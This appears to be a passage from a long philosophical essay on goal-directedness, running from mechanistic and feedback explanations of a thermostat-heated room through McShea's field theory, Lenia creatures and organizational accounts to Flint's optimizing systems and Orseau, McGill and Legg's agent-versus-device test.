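Their version is easier to apply to a thermostat, because the heater's cycle has no natural finish. But a list of parts doesn't show what a feedback loop will do. In 2010, Bechtel and Abrahamsen discussed the daily rhythm of fruit flies, in which a protein slows its own production after a delay. Researchers needed equations to find out whether such a loop would keep oscillating or settle down. Similarly, the heated room's temperature goes up and down when it is 40°F outside but settles at 68°F when it is 18°F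 outside, even though the parts are the same.

### Prediction without explanation

Mechanists object that a deduction from laws, as in the covering-law model, may predict an event without explaining it. Suppose someone keeps records all winter and finds a formula that links the overnight low to the time the heater first comes on. The formula might predict tomorrow's time to the minute, but it wouldn't explain why the heater comes on, and it would fail if someone moved the thermostat to another wall.

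Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that this formula isn't a law. The objection is harder to answer for Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, which reproduced the squid's nerve impulse very accurately. Carl Craver points out that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied that their equations explained the impulse. On his account, the explanation came later, as researchers discovered how ion channels work.

Kaplan and Craver turned this objection into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a model in neuroscience explains only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. Ross (2015) reports in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that the variables must correspond to parts, activities or features of their organisation, and the relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations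 between the parts. Kaplan later wrote that a few such matches are enough, but that more relevant detail improves the explanation.

The room's equation meets this requirement, because k belongs to the walls, h to the heater and the thresholds to the contact. We can compare it with a simpler model that only describes the attraction towards 68°F:

dT/dt = −r(T − 68)

With r at 2.15 per hour, the simpler model correctly predicts that the room takes about 61 minutes to warm from 50°F to 66°F when it is 40°F outside. When it is 30°F outside, the room takes about 91 minutes, but the model still predicts 61. On a 10°F day, the model predicts that the room will recover, but it never does. We could adjust r for each day's weather, but the model gives us no way to calculate the adjustment, because r doesn't correspond to any part of the room.

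### Whether an attractor model can explain

One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is a more successful model of this kind, named after Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. People can wag their index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, or in mirror image. If they start in parallel and speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to the mirror-image pattern. Let φ be how far the fingers are out of step, with 0° for mirror image and 180° for parallel. The model is

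dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. While b/a is above 1/4, both patterns are target states. If b/a is 1, fingers less than about 104° out of step move towards mirror image, and fingers further out of step move towards parallel. When b/a falls to 0.3, the dividing line is at about 146°, so a smaller disturbance is enough to end the parallel pattern. Below 1/4, only the mirror-image pattern is stable. The model also predicts that slowing down won't by itself bring back the parallel pattern.

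But φ, a and b describe the movement and not any nerve or muscle, so on Kaplan and Craver's view the model describes the movement without explaining it. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein had argued in 2008 that a model explains if it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Ross thinks this defence is open to the mechanists' objection because it relies on the model's success at prediction.

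Ross's own defence instead starts from the fact that nerve cells with different kinds of channel often fire in similar ways. A model with one variable for what makes a cell fire and another for what resets it can represent all these cells, and each firing traces a loop on a graph of the two variables. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Batterman's work on minimal models, Ross argues that such a model can explain the shared behaviour even though it doesn't represent each cell's mechanism.

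This seems right if we want to know why different cells behave alike. A detailed account of one thermostat's metal strip doesn't explain why a thermostat with a mercury tube also keeps a room warm, and adding more detail about the strip would make that explanation worse. But the simple model is not enough by itself. Someone also has to show that the differences between the cells don't matter, by deriving the same simple behaviour from each cell's mechanism. If we want to know why one particular heater came on, Kaplan and Craver's requirement is more reasonable.

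### Choosing what the mechanism is for

Mechanists explain how parts produce a phenomenon, so they first have to choose which phenomenon to explain. The heater's parts warm the room, but they also click, wear down the contact and add to the electricity bill. If we call them a mechanism for keeping the room warm, we may already have assumed a goal.

Machamer and colleagues acknowledge this choice when they call the end of a mechanism a "privileged endpoint", such as rest, equilibrium or a finished product. The end may be privileged because it is what we set out to understand, or because it completes what we regard as a single process. They also say that a part has a function only within a context that we consider significant.

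None of this requires the system to have a goal. Someone who studies gardens may choose to explain how the wind produces the leaf pile because she is interested in leaves. A goal is harder to avoid when we call a mechanism broken. A thermostat stuck in the "off" position still takes part in a regular process, so calling it broken requires a standard for what it should do, which its parts alone don't provide. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition needs a similar standard because it mentions a function from the start.

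### Feedback in causal models

Researchers often represent causal relations with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, explains that standard versions can't represent the feedback that keeps a system stable, because they usually allow no loops and don't include rates of change. In a heated room, the temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature, so the arrows would form a loop.

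Weinberger uses the dynamic causal models that Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon developed in 1994, which separate a quantity from its rate of change. The room's temperature affects the heater, the heater affects the rate of warming, and that rate determines the temperature a moment later.

A bathtub with the tap running and the drain open shows why the timescale matters. Suppose 10 litres flow in every minute, and the outflow is 0.5 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth. The water settles at 20 centimetres. Doubling the drain's effectiveness raises the outflow to 20 litres a minute, but the depth then falls to 10 centimetres and the outflow returns to 10 litres a minute. The drain therefore affects the outflow a minute later, but in the long run only the inflow affects it. Weinberger accepts both causal models because they describe different timescales.

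The long-run model fails if someone uses a hose to hold the water at a fixed depth. Some researchers have concluded that such models aren't properly causal. Weinberger replies that the models apply only when we leave certain quantities free to adjust. A long-run model of a thermostat has the same limitation. If another heater held the room at 72°F, the thermostat would keep its own heater off, and the weather would no longer affect how long the thermostat's heater ran.

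He also corrects the common claim that the Watt governor, which Nagel had used as an example, holds an engine at one speed. The governor reliably matches the supply of steam to the load, but the engine's speed changes with the load. A heavier load needs more steam, the valve lets in more steam only if the balls hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. With the arms described earlier, a load that needed them at 34° would keep the engine at 60 turns a minute, while a lighter load that needed them at 53° would let it run at 70. Weinberger thinks the same is true of many processes in the body, where blood pressure and temperature vary with what the organism needs.

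This bears on whether a goal is built into a system. The governor is a proportional controller, so its correction depends on how far the current speed is from some reference speed. According to Weinberger, nothing inside it corresponds to a desired speed. An integral controller, such as a car's cruise control, also adds up past departures and keeps correcting until no departure remains, which requires it to keep track of its set value internally. So only some devices with negative feedback keep track of a set value internally, and doing so doesn't show that a device wants anything.

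### How good control hides a cause

We can compare these controllers in the room with k at 0.5 per hour. Suppose a proportional heater adds 4.5(68 − T) degrees per hour. The room settles when this equals the heat lost, 0.5(T − T_out), which gives T = 61.2 + 0.1T_out. The table shows the room's settling temperature, or its average temperature with the on/off thermostat.

| Outdoor temperature | Constant heat of 14°F per hour | Proportional control | On/off thermostat | Integral control |
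|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°F | 58°F | 64.2°F | 68.1°F | 68°F |
| 40°F | 68°F | 65.2°F | 68.0°F | 68°F |
| 60°F | 88°F | 67.2°F | 67.9°F | 68°F |

With constant heat, a one-degree change outdoors changes the room's temperature by one degree. Proportional control reduces the change in the room to a tenth of a degree, and integral control eliminates it. With the on/off thermostat, the room is slightly warmer on average on colder days, because it warms very slowly near the top of the band and so spends more of its time there.

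Someone who had only these averages for the on/off thermostat might conclude that the weather hardly affects the room, or that cold weather warms it a little. Adding records of the heater wouldn't correct the mistake. The heater runs nearly five times as long on a 30°F day as on a 60°F day, and the extra running time keeps the room about 30°F warmer than it would otherwise be on the colder day. But because the room differs by only 0.2°F between the two days, it would be easy to infer that the heater does almost nothing. Many statistical methods for finding causes assume that a cause and its effect will be correlated, and here the thermostat almost removes the correlation.

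The weather affects the room's temperature again if we hold the heater's output constant, or if it gets so cold that the heater never switches off. "The room stays near 68°F whatever the weather" is a good generalisation for most of the winter, but anyone who mistook it for a law about rooms and weather would expect the room to stay warm after the heater broke.

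## 2012 to 2026: goal-directedness as a matter of degree in nature

Nagel and Bedau both tried to show that a marble in a bowl has no goal. In 2012, the biologist Daniel McShea instead proposed that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that a marble has very little of it. He proposed that systems with goals share a physical arrangement, in which something small moves inside something larger that directs it, and he accepted that the marble has this arrangement too.

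### Fields that direct from outside

McShea treated plasticity and persistence as typical signs of goal-directed behaviour, not as its definition, and asked how a system produces them. A bacterium in a dish finds food from many starting points and resumes its course after a current pushes it aside. It can do this because the food gives off chemicals whose concentration rises towards the source. Without that gradient, the bacterium would wander at random.

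McShea called the gradient a field. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) use the word for any physical structure that surrounds smaller things. The earth's magnetic field guides some sea turtles back to the beach where they hatched. The wall of a balloon is a field for the gas inside, and the laws and customs that govern buying gum at a petrol station are a field for the customer. Collisions between things of similar size, such as billiard balls, can change their course but don't produce plasticity or persistence.

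Goal-directed behaviour also needs working parts. A homing torpedo needs its electronics to turn, but information about the target ship's location comes only from the sound spreading through the water. Young sunflowers turn to follow the sun. They have an internal daily rhythm, but they stop turning from east to west if a greenhouse lamp stays in one place. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) makes the same division between internal parts and external guidance for a beetle that walks away from a dung pile wherever it starts. The beetle needs its eyes and nerves, and field theory is compatible with a mechanistic explanation of how they work.

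In a heated room, the field is the surrounding house, including the walls, the heater and the thermostat, and it directs the air. The goal of 68°F is in the position of the thermostat's dial, so it is outside the air but inside the house.

A field alone doesn't determine the goal, though. Babcock and McShea consider an organism that moves towards light in one phase of its life and away from it in another, because a gene has switched. They reply that there are probably two goal-directed systems, one in which the light guides the organism and another in which something larger than the gene controls the switch. The second system may explain when the switch changes. But the light's position explains only why the organism swims left rather than right. To explain why it swims towards the light rather than away from it, we have to cite the state of the switch, which is inside the organism.

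The theory also uses the word "external" in an unusually broad sense. In a developing sea urchin, a field inside the embryo seems to guide the cells that form the skeleton, and it counts as external because it is outside those cells. The gardener's wish for a clear lawn is harder to describe as external. Following the philosopher David Hume, Babcock and McShea distinguish wants from the conscious thinking that wants direct. Someone who intends to buy bread may start thinking about her car keys or answer the telephone, but the intention keeps bringing her thoughts back to bread. They suggest that an intention is a field surrounding conscious thought. They admit that little is known about how the brain does this, and in one common model, a decision passes along a chain of brain areas, none nested inside another.

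### The marble and the undiscovered law

Babcock supports his view of marbles and pendulums with a thought experiment. He imagines that someone discovers a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes look for food. Microbes would then seem more like falling rocks, but they would move exactly as before. He concludes that the law would make their behaviour less mysterious but no less goal-directed, and that the same is true of marbles and gravity.

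This works against anyone who thinks that a goal disappears when we find a law. It is less effective against Bennett, who would say that if one simple mechanism explained everything microbes do to get food, getting food was never their goal.

Babcock ranks systems by how far they can stray from their course and still return to it. A falling rock hardly strays. A marble in a bowl may circle for several seconds, and a bacterium has a much wider range of movements. McShea (2016) argues in *Freedom and purpose in biology* that goal-directed behaviour arises when an entity's freedom to wander and the field's control over it are in balance.

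Field theory partly answers Nagel's worry that the concept would apply to almost everything. It excludes some cases, such as the colliding billiard balls or a leaf that blows about an open car park without returning anywhere. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, also holds that some evolutionary trends are not goal-directed. But the theory still counts most things that settle into a stable condition as goal-directed. Babcock includes hurricanes, and he also thinks hardness can have a function for rocks on a beach, because waves wear the softer ones away.

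So the concept has some content, but it explains little in the simplest cases. Once we have described gravity and the shape of the bowl, we can't predict anything more by adding that the marble has a slight goal. The concept could still be useful for comparing systems if we can measure how goal-directed each one is.

### Scoring bacteria and a person

Lee and McShea devised a score for each of the two signs. Their measure of persistence is

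P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the entity closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. An entity that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves towards the goal scores 1. Near a wall or the edge of a grid, R has to be adjusted because fewer moves are possible.

To measure plasticity, they compared the length of each path with its starting distance from the goal. If starting one centimetre further away typically adds two centimetres to the path, plasticity is 1/2. An entity that always goes straight to the goal scores 1.

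Lee and McShea first applied the scores to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, with an attractive chemical at one end and none at the other. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction. Their straight runs last longer when the concentration of the chemical is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and divided the channel into eleven bands. In one band near the middle, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) were towards the chemical, giving a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05 in nine bands, and they thought the scores differed in the two end bands because of how they had filtered the data. Plasticity was 0.71 with one line across the channel as the goal and 0.50 with a line closer to the chemical's source.

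In the other experiment, one person searched by touch for a heat source under a metal plate, moving a finger along the lines of a grid. He made 40 searches, each starting from the centre. When the source was between one and two grid units away, 89 of his 136 moves (65%) brought him closer, compared with 38% expected by chance, so his persistence was 0.44. He could feel the heat from about four units away on average, and he was more persistent inside that distance than outside it. His plasticity was 0.18.

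Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, persistence and plasticity. In their two experiments, the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person scored the reverse. Lee and McShea warned that these scores can't be used to determine whether something is goal-directed, and that the experiments were too different for a meaningful comparison between people and bacteria.

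That second warning weakens their evidence that the components are independent, because the evidence relies on comparing the same two experiments. One of their thought experiments supports the conclusion better. It describes a person who zigzags so finely that nearly every step brings them slightly closer to the target, which makes them persistent even though their path is very long.

The grid may also explain much of the person's low plasticity. Lee and McShea measured his starting distance in a straight line but counted his path in steps along the grid. A source four units across and three units up is five units away but takes at least seven steps to reach. If every source lay in that direction, a perfect search would score only 0.71. Most points on the grid were also more than four units from the centre, so he probably began many of the searches without feeling any heat.

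### The marble's score

We can calculate the same scores for a marble that rolls back and forth through the bottom of a bowl. Suppose each swing carries it 80% as far as the one before, and friction is proportional to its speed. Each inward roll then takes slightly longer than the outward roll that follows, so the marble moves towards the bottom about 52% of the time. In total, it travels nine times its starting distance from the bottom.

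| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, in most of the channel | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.71 or 0.50 |
| Person, within 12 units of the heat source | 0.09 to 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Marble, followed until it comes to rest | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| Marble, followed until it first reaches the bottom | 1 | 1 |

The marble is as persistent as the bacteria if we follow it until it comes to rest. But in Lee and McShea's basic model, a trial ends as soon as the entity reaches the goal, and the marble then gets perfect scores. So does a falling rock, though Babcock puts rocks at the bottom of his scale, and so does a room with its heater disconnected, because it cools steadily towards 40°F.

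The scores are higher for systems that take a direct route, but Babcock ranks systems higher if they can go astray and recover. Measuring that ability would require disturbing a system in many different ways and recording when it recovers.

### Heylighen's energy condition

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) argues that treating a goal as an attractor, another name for a target state, can explain plasticity, persistence and negative feedback. The bottom of a bowl is also an attractor for a ball rolling in it, so he adds that a goal-directed system must be far from equilibrium, meaning that it stays in its present condition only while energy flows through it.

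The condition doesn't restrict goals to living things. CLEA's *A Research Story*, an account of work by Heylighen's research group, describes a model of how goals arose that doesn't depend on any specific biological or chemical setting.

The heated room meets Heylighen's condition, because on a 40°F day it needs the heater to stay near 68°F. If the thermostat is stuck off, the room settles at 40°F and needs no heating to stay there, so 40°F doesn't count as its goal, which Bedau feared it would. But if the thermostat is stuck on, the room settles at 90°F and needs a constant supply of energy to stay there. The condition would then allow 90°F to be the room's goal, although the thermostat is just as broken.

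The eddy behind the wall also meets the condition, because it lasts only while the wind blows. The condition therefore groups the eddy with the gardener and excludes the marble, but most people would classify them differently.

### Patterns that avoid what they can't sense

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) challenged the energy condition with experiments in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life. Each cell on Lenia's grid has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being either on or off. At every step, a weighted average of the values around a cell determines whether the cell's own value grows or shrinks. Some patterns hold together as they travel across the grid, and researchers call them creatures.

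Cool and colleagues left parts of the grid out of the averages to see what happens when a creature meets an area it can't sense. If 30% by weight of a cell's surroundings are hidden and the visible part contributes 0.12, the program divides 0.12 by 0.7 to get about 0.17, as if the hidden part were like the visible part.

They tested four creatures in ten layouts of hidden areas. Each creature started in the middle of each layout, once facing each of 360 directions, and each run lasted 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to steer away from hidden areas or travel along their edges. The one that survived longest on average, called the Orbium, began to turn left when a hidden area came within range on its right, and turned more sharply as it got closer. Another sometimes collapsed into an oscillating shape in front of a hidden area, then set off in the opposite direction. The fourth creature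 died when it met a hidden area.

They named this avoidance agnosiophobia, meaning fear of the unknown. Nobody had designed it. They traced it to the same rules that hold the creatures together, not to any representation of danger.

To find out how it worked, Cool and colleagues put a hidden three-by-three-cell patch at each point on a creature's body. They counted the creature as recovered if its mix of cell values returned to the range seen in 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed creature. Creatures generally turned away from the side with the patch. The patches that caused the sharpest turns were next to patches that killed the creature or changed it permanently. Creatures made large turns only after long recoveries in which their shape became badly distorted. Cool and colleagues concluded that the sharpest turns occur when a disturbance pushes a creature close to the edge of its basin of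 attraction.

A creature recovers its shape but not necessarily its direction, because it holds together equally well whichever way it faces. Similarly, a marble in a straight gutter always returns to the lowest line but may stop at a different point along it. Unlike the marble's change of position, the Orbium's change of direction has a benefit, because it takes the Orbium away from danger. The fourth creature can also face any direction, but patches along most of its front kill it before it can turn.

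Cool and colleagues point out that Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, so Heylighen's condition excludes Lenia's creatures even though they show many of the usual signs of a goal. The researchers suggest instead ranking systems by the structure of their attractors and basins, on a scale that would include marbles. They haven't yet produced such a measure, and they tested only four creatures with one kind of disturbance.

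Heylighen could reply that the computer running Lenia uses energy. But so does a computer simulating a marble, so by that reasoning the simulated marble would also have a goal. He could instead deny that simulated things have goals, but then he would need a reason that doesn't depend on their behaviour.

Even if Lenia's creatures count as goal-directed, on Wright's analysis they don't turn away for the sake of survival. Turning away helps them survive, but that isn't why they turn. Cool and colleagues accept that the same kind of dynamics could have turned a creature towards the hidden area.

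### Organisms that keep themselves going

A Lenia creature keeps its shape, but the rules that make this possible come from the program. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that an organism helps to produce the conditions for its own existence, and that these conditions are its goal. A heart pumps blood around the body, which keeps the whole body alive, including the heart. On this "organizational" account, the heart's present effects give it a purpose, so we don't need to refer to the hearts of the organism's ancestors.

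The thermostat doesn't qualify, because a warm room doesn't build or repair the metal strip. Its goal has to come from the people who use it. A candle flame is harder to exclude, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Mossio and Bich call this a cycle. They contrast it with "closure", in which a system also produces the structures that direct its processes, and these structures depend on one another. Babcock objects that they give no example of the two levels of causation that closure involves. Blood vessels seem to be one, because they direct the flow of blood and consist of cells that the blood keeps alive.

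Mossio and Bich concede that flames and hurricanes would have goals if they really helped to maintain themselves, though of a radically different kind. Babcock takes this concession to mean that goals aren't unique to life. Another objection, from the philosopher Justin Garson, is that an organizational account of functions implies that panic disorders have a function, because they help to keep themselves going. Mossio and Bich could perhaps answer that a panic disorder maintains itself without maintaining the person who has it.

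The disagreement with field theory is partly about where standards come from. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but the cell's standard comes from the cell itself. They are writing about agency, which they think requires more than having a goal. They argue that if we attribute agency wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state, we can no longer distinguish a system's own standards from those a user imposes. McShea and Babcock use field theory to question several sharp divisions of this sort, including the one between systems that can intend or prefer things and systems that can't.

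The bacteria in the channel show why it matters where the standard for success comes from. The chemical attracted them, and although they couldn't use it as food, Lee and McShea could still treat it as the goal and score the bacteria on how well they pursued it. On the organizational account, a bacterium's goal is its own continued existence, so swimming towards the chemical was a mistake. Field theory makes it harder to call this a mistake, because the bacteria followed the field successfully.

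### Goals that last as long as an action

The gardener will survive whether or not she clears the lawn, so the goal of continuing to exist doesn't explain why she rakes. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the organizational approach to cases like hers. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor in the interplay between what an organism senses and how it moves. When the gardener sees a leaf, she pulls the rake, which changes what she sees next. If she stops to talk to a neighbour, she goes back to the leaves afterwards, but once the lawn is clear she no longer returns to raking.

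They also describe goals as second-order constraints, meaning constraints on other constraints. The gardener's many habits shape her movements, and her present goal limits which habits come into play. Her goals are connected as means and ends, and the whole network is tied to maintaining her as a being that perceives and acts. They call this network a heterarchy because no single goal always ranks above the others.

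Barandiaran and Rama offer this as an alternative to theories in which natural selection determines what counts as an error. The gardener can therefore fail by her own standards even if raking never helped her ancestors. But Garson's objection may apply too. If she compulsively rakes a bare lawn every night, that habit also keeps drawing her back and may strengthen itself each time. To call it a disorder rather than a goal, Barandiaran and Rama would have to show that it interferes with the rest of her goals.

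### Walsh's explanations without causes

Field theory and the organizational account both describe causes. The philosopher Denis Walsh, who argued in *Mechanism and purpose* that goal-based and mechanistic explanations can't replace each other, thinks a goal explains the means to it without causing them. He starts from the observable ability of some systems to reach the same end in varied conditions by changing what they do. If the gardener's goal had been to shelter hedgehogs, she would have raked the leaves under the hedge rather than into the corner. What she does depends on her goal, although the goal doesn't cause it. Walsh's goal-based explanations resemble equilibrium explanations in omitting the particular causes, but they explain the means rather than the end.

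Critics object that this assumes the goal it should explain. We infer that an organism has a goal because its actions keep leading to the same end, then cite the goal to explain those actions. Walsh can answer that the inferred goal also lets us predict actions we haven't seen, such as the gardener sweeping if her rake breaks. He can also say that every explanation takes something for granted, and that why an organism has goals at all is a separate question. The organizational account might provide a causal answer to that question, since an organism that never did what it needed to survive would soon die.

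It is less clear that Walsh's explanations are free of causes. To give the gardener a different goal, we would have to change her mind, perhaps by telling her about the hedgehogs. Her new wish would then cause her to rake differently. To make a bacterium seek something else, we would have to change its receptors. In both cases, the behaviour depends on the goal because it depends on some present state of the organism.

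López-Díaz and Gershenson defend Walsh against the charge that he believes in a special life force, and they accept starting from the whole organism. They object to any account that invokes agency without specifying which interventions would count for or against it. Walsh's view suggests testing the bacteria by putting food at one end of the channel and the useless chemical at the other. If the bacteria kept swimming towards the chemical, the goal of feeding wouldn't explain where they went.

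## 2018 to 2026: definitions and tests from research on artificial agents

A computer program is far easier to interfere with than a bacterium. Researchers who study artificial agents can change a number in a program's memory while it runs and see whether it still produces the same result. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint used this kind of interference to define a broad class of systems that return to a target state. Other researchers proposed scores for how well a goal explains what a system does.

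### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction to a smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. He starts with the whole system rather than separating an agent from the thing it acts on. On a building site, the system includes the builders, the bricks and the plans. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day.

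His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible by repeatedly moving x a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Here 4x(x² − 2) is the slope at x. Starting from 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and later ones approach 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still reaches 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

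Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can store, but the actual basin is smaller. The program reaches the right answer from any starting value between 0.01 and 15. If it starts at −1, it goes to −1.41421 instead. If it starts at 0, it stops at once because the slope is zero, and if it starts at 100, it overshoots by more at every step.

He proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems:

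- Robustness is the number of ways in which we can perturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how large the perturbations can be.
- Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on.
- Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target state and leave it just as good at getting there.

A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or gives it a push. Suppose we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball on its own, but the robot can lift it over. The robot therefore makes the system more robust. It also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable the robot or make it carry the ball uphill.

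The first three rows of the table follow Flint, and the others apply his measures to the room and the yard.

| System | Recovers from | Separate part that does the work | Small change that gives it a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Changes in the ball's position or speed | None | None |
| Ball, valley and robot | The same changes, and barriers | The robot | A change in the robot's memory |
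| Tree | Loss of leaves, branches or even the trunk | None | None, since every cell would need the same genetic change |
| Heated room | An open window | The thermostat and heater | A turn of the dial |
| Leaves and eddy | A kick | The wind and the wall, arguably | None |
| Leaves and gardener | A kick, or the loss of the wall | The gardener | A request to use the other corner |

Retargetability groups the thermostat with the gardener and the eddy with the ball, much as most people would. But a marble in a long tray balanced on a pivot is also retargetable. A light touch tips the tray, and the marble then returns to the other end after every push. A thermostat with its dial glued in place is harder to retarget but keeps the room just as warm.

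### Cooling rocks and one-step solutions

Flint's definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin but doesn't say how much smaller. This requirement excludes a bottle cap, which only keeps water where it already is. Flint also excludes the universe as a whole, or counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system. The universe tends towards disorder, but almost every possible arrangement of its particles is disordered, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin.

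A hot rock that cools to the temperature of the air is harder to classify. If we describe the rock only by its temperature, it can start at any of a wide range of values and ends at a single one, so it counts as an optimizing system. If we describe every molecule in the rock and the air, nearly all the ways of distributing the energy give both the same temperature. The target then nearly fills the basin, so the rock doesn't count as an optimizing system.

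Insisting on the molecular description excludes the rock, but it also excludes the ball in the valley. As the ball slows down, its energy turns into heat, and there are vastly more molecular arrangements with the energy spread out as heat than with the ball still rolling. So neither description includes Flint's ball while excluding the rock.

Another objection is that a program can find the best answer without improving an estimate. To minimize (x² − 2)², it could set the slope to zero, solve the equation by algebra and keep the positive solution. One reply is to treat the whole computer as the system, since it can start in any of many states and end with 1.41421 in its memory. But if someone then overwrites the answer, nothing restores it. It seems better to accept that some ways of optimizing involve no return to a target state, and that the definition does not cover them.

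A reviewer of the essay objected that the definition only restates what mathematicians call an attractor, a connection Flint also points out. The reviewer added that "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a perturbed system that stays in the basin will still move to the target. This second objection is right if the basin covers everything a perturbation can change, including barriers and the robot's memory.

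The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can bring about an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A thermostat can't do this because it would never detect that someone had connected it to an air conditioner.

For our purposes, the main limitation of the definition is that it describes the return without explaining it. Saying that a room warmed up after someone aired it "because it is an optimizing system" implies that it would also have recovered from other disturbances, much as saying that a glass broke "because it was brittle" implies that it would also have broken if someone had dropped it another way. But the room's tendency to recover is one of the facts we want to explain, and for that we still need an equilibrium explanation or an account of the parts. Flint's measures can help us find one, because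 if a ball gets past a barrier, something other than gravity must be moving it.

### When a goal explains better than its rivals

Another proposal counts behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains it better than rival explanations do. Bennett's unity condition already compared goal-based explanations with mechanistic ones, but it didn't produce a score. A score requires criteria for a good explanation, and the obvious ones are accuracy, power and simplicity.

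Even accuracy can be measured in different ways. Suppose one explanation always predicts that the heater will switch a minute later than it does, while another is exactly right half the time and an hour off the rest of the time. The first has a smaller average error, but the second makes more exact predictions.

An explanation is more powerful if it rules out more behaviour. "The heater keeps the room between 40°F and 90°F" is perfectly accurate on a 40°F day, but it would also be true of a heater that switched on and off at random. Simplicity is difficult to measure because, as with Dennett's patterns, the length of a description depends on what we take for granted.

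An explanation can meet all three criteria and still be wrong about what is inside the system. If a short rule reproduces everything a complicated thermostat does, the criteria favour the short rule, even though the thermostat doesn't use it. This makes sense if we only want to predict what the heater will do, but a mechanist would say we still haven't explained the thermostat.

Agents that fail to reach their goals are a more serious problem. Suppose a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and drowns. "It wanted to be in the trap" predicts this better than "it wanted sugar", because a wasp good at getting sugar would have stayed out. By the same reasoning, a weak chess player who nearly always loses would seem to be trying to lose.

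We can deal with this by including the agent's limits in the explanation. The chess player wants to win but looks only two moves ahead. An animal may be unable to tell some things apart. Suppose a sweet berry gains it 2 points, a poisonous one loses it 100, and the two look the same to it. It should avoid them all if more than one berry in 51 is poisonous. To someone who can tell the berries apart, it would seem to be ignoring good food. This approach also handles the gardener who rakes through the leaves for a ring that is in her pocket, because the explanation can include her false belief.

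But if we can add any limits we like, we can fit a goal to anything. We could say the marble wants to reach the rim of the bowl but always mistakes down for up. To prevent this, we have to treat every added limit as making the explanation less simple. The marble's supposed mistake then isn't worth including, since gravity already predicts the same movements. The wasp's limits may be worth including if they also predict what wasps do away from traps.

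### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A device description lists how a system responds to its inputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible device descriptions, and M_g the same average over the possible goals. If we start with no preference between agents and devices, Bayes' rule gives

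P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

We can give shorter descriptions more weight, for example 2^(−L) for a description of L bits. Suppose we compare one goal with one device rule, and both predict the behaviour perfectly. If the rule is three bits longer, the probability that the system is an agent is 8/9.

Orseau and colleagues think that a thermostat is close to the dividing line, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. This makes the probability that the thermostat is an agent about 1/2. If someone puts an ice pack on the thermostat in a room that is warm enough, the goal predicts that the heater stays off, while the rule correctly predicts that it comes on, provided "cold" refers to the thermostat's metal strip. If we assume that an agent errs 1% of the time, this result lowers the probability from 1/2 to about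 1%. The goal-based description could account for the result by adding that the thermostat mistakes the strip's temperature for the room's, but it would then be longer.

Their example of a system very well suited to a goal-based description is the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that chooses a move directly from the board position without looking ahead. A description of it as a device would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal-based description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

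To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on what was directly in front of the triangle and on its last move. The possible goals were the four balloons. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they reported.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
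| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns back for another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The indirect path to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct path to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which outweighs the detours as evidence.

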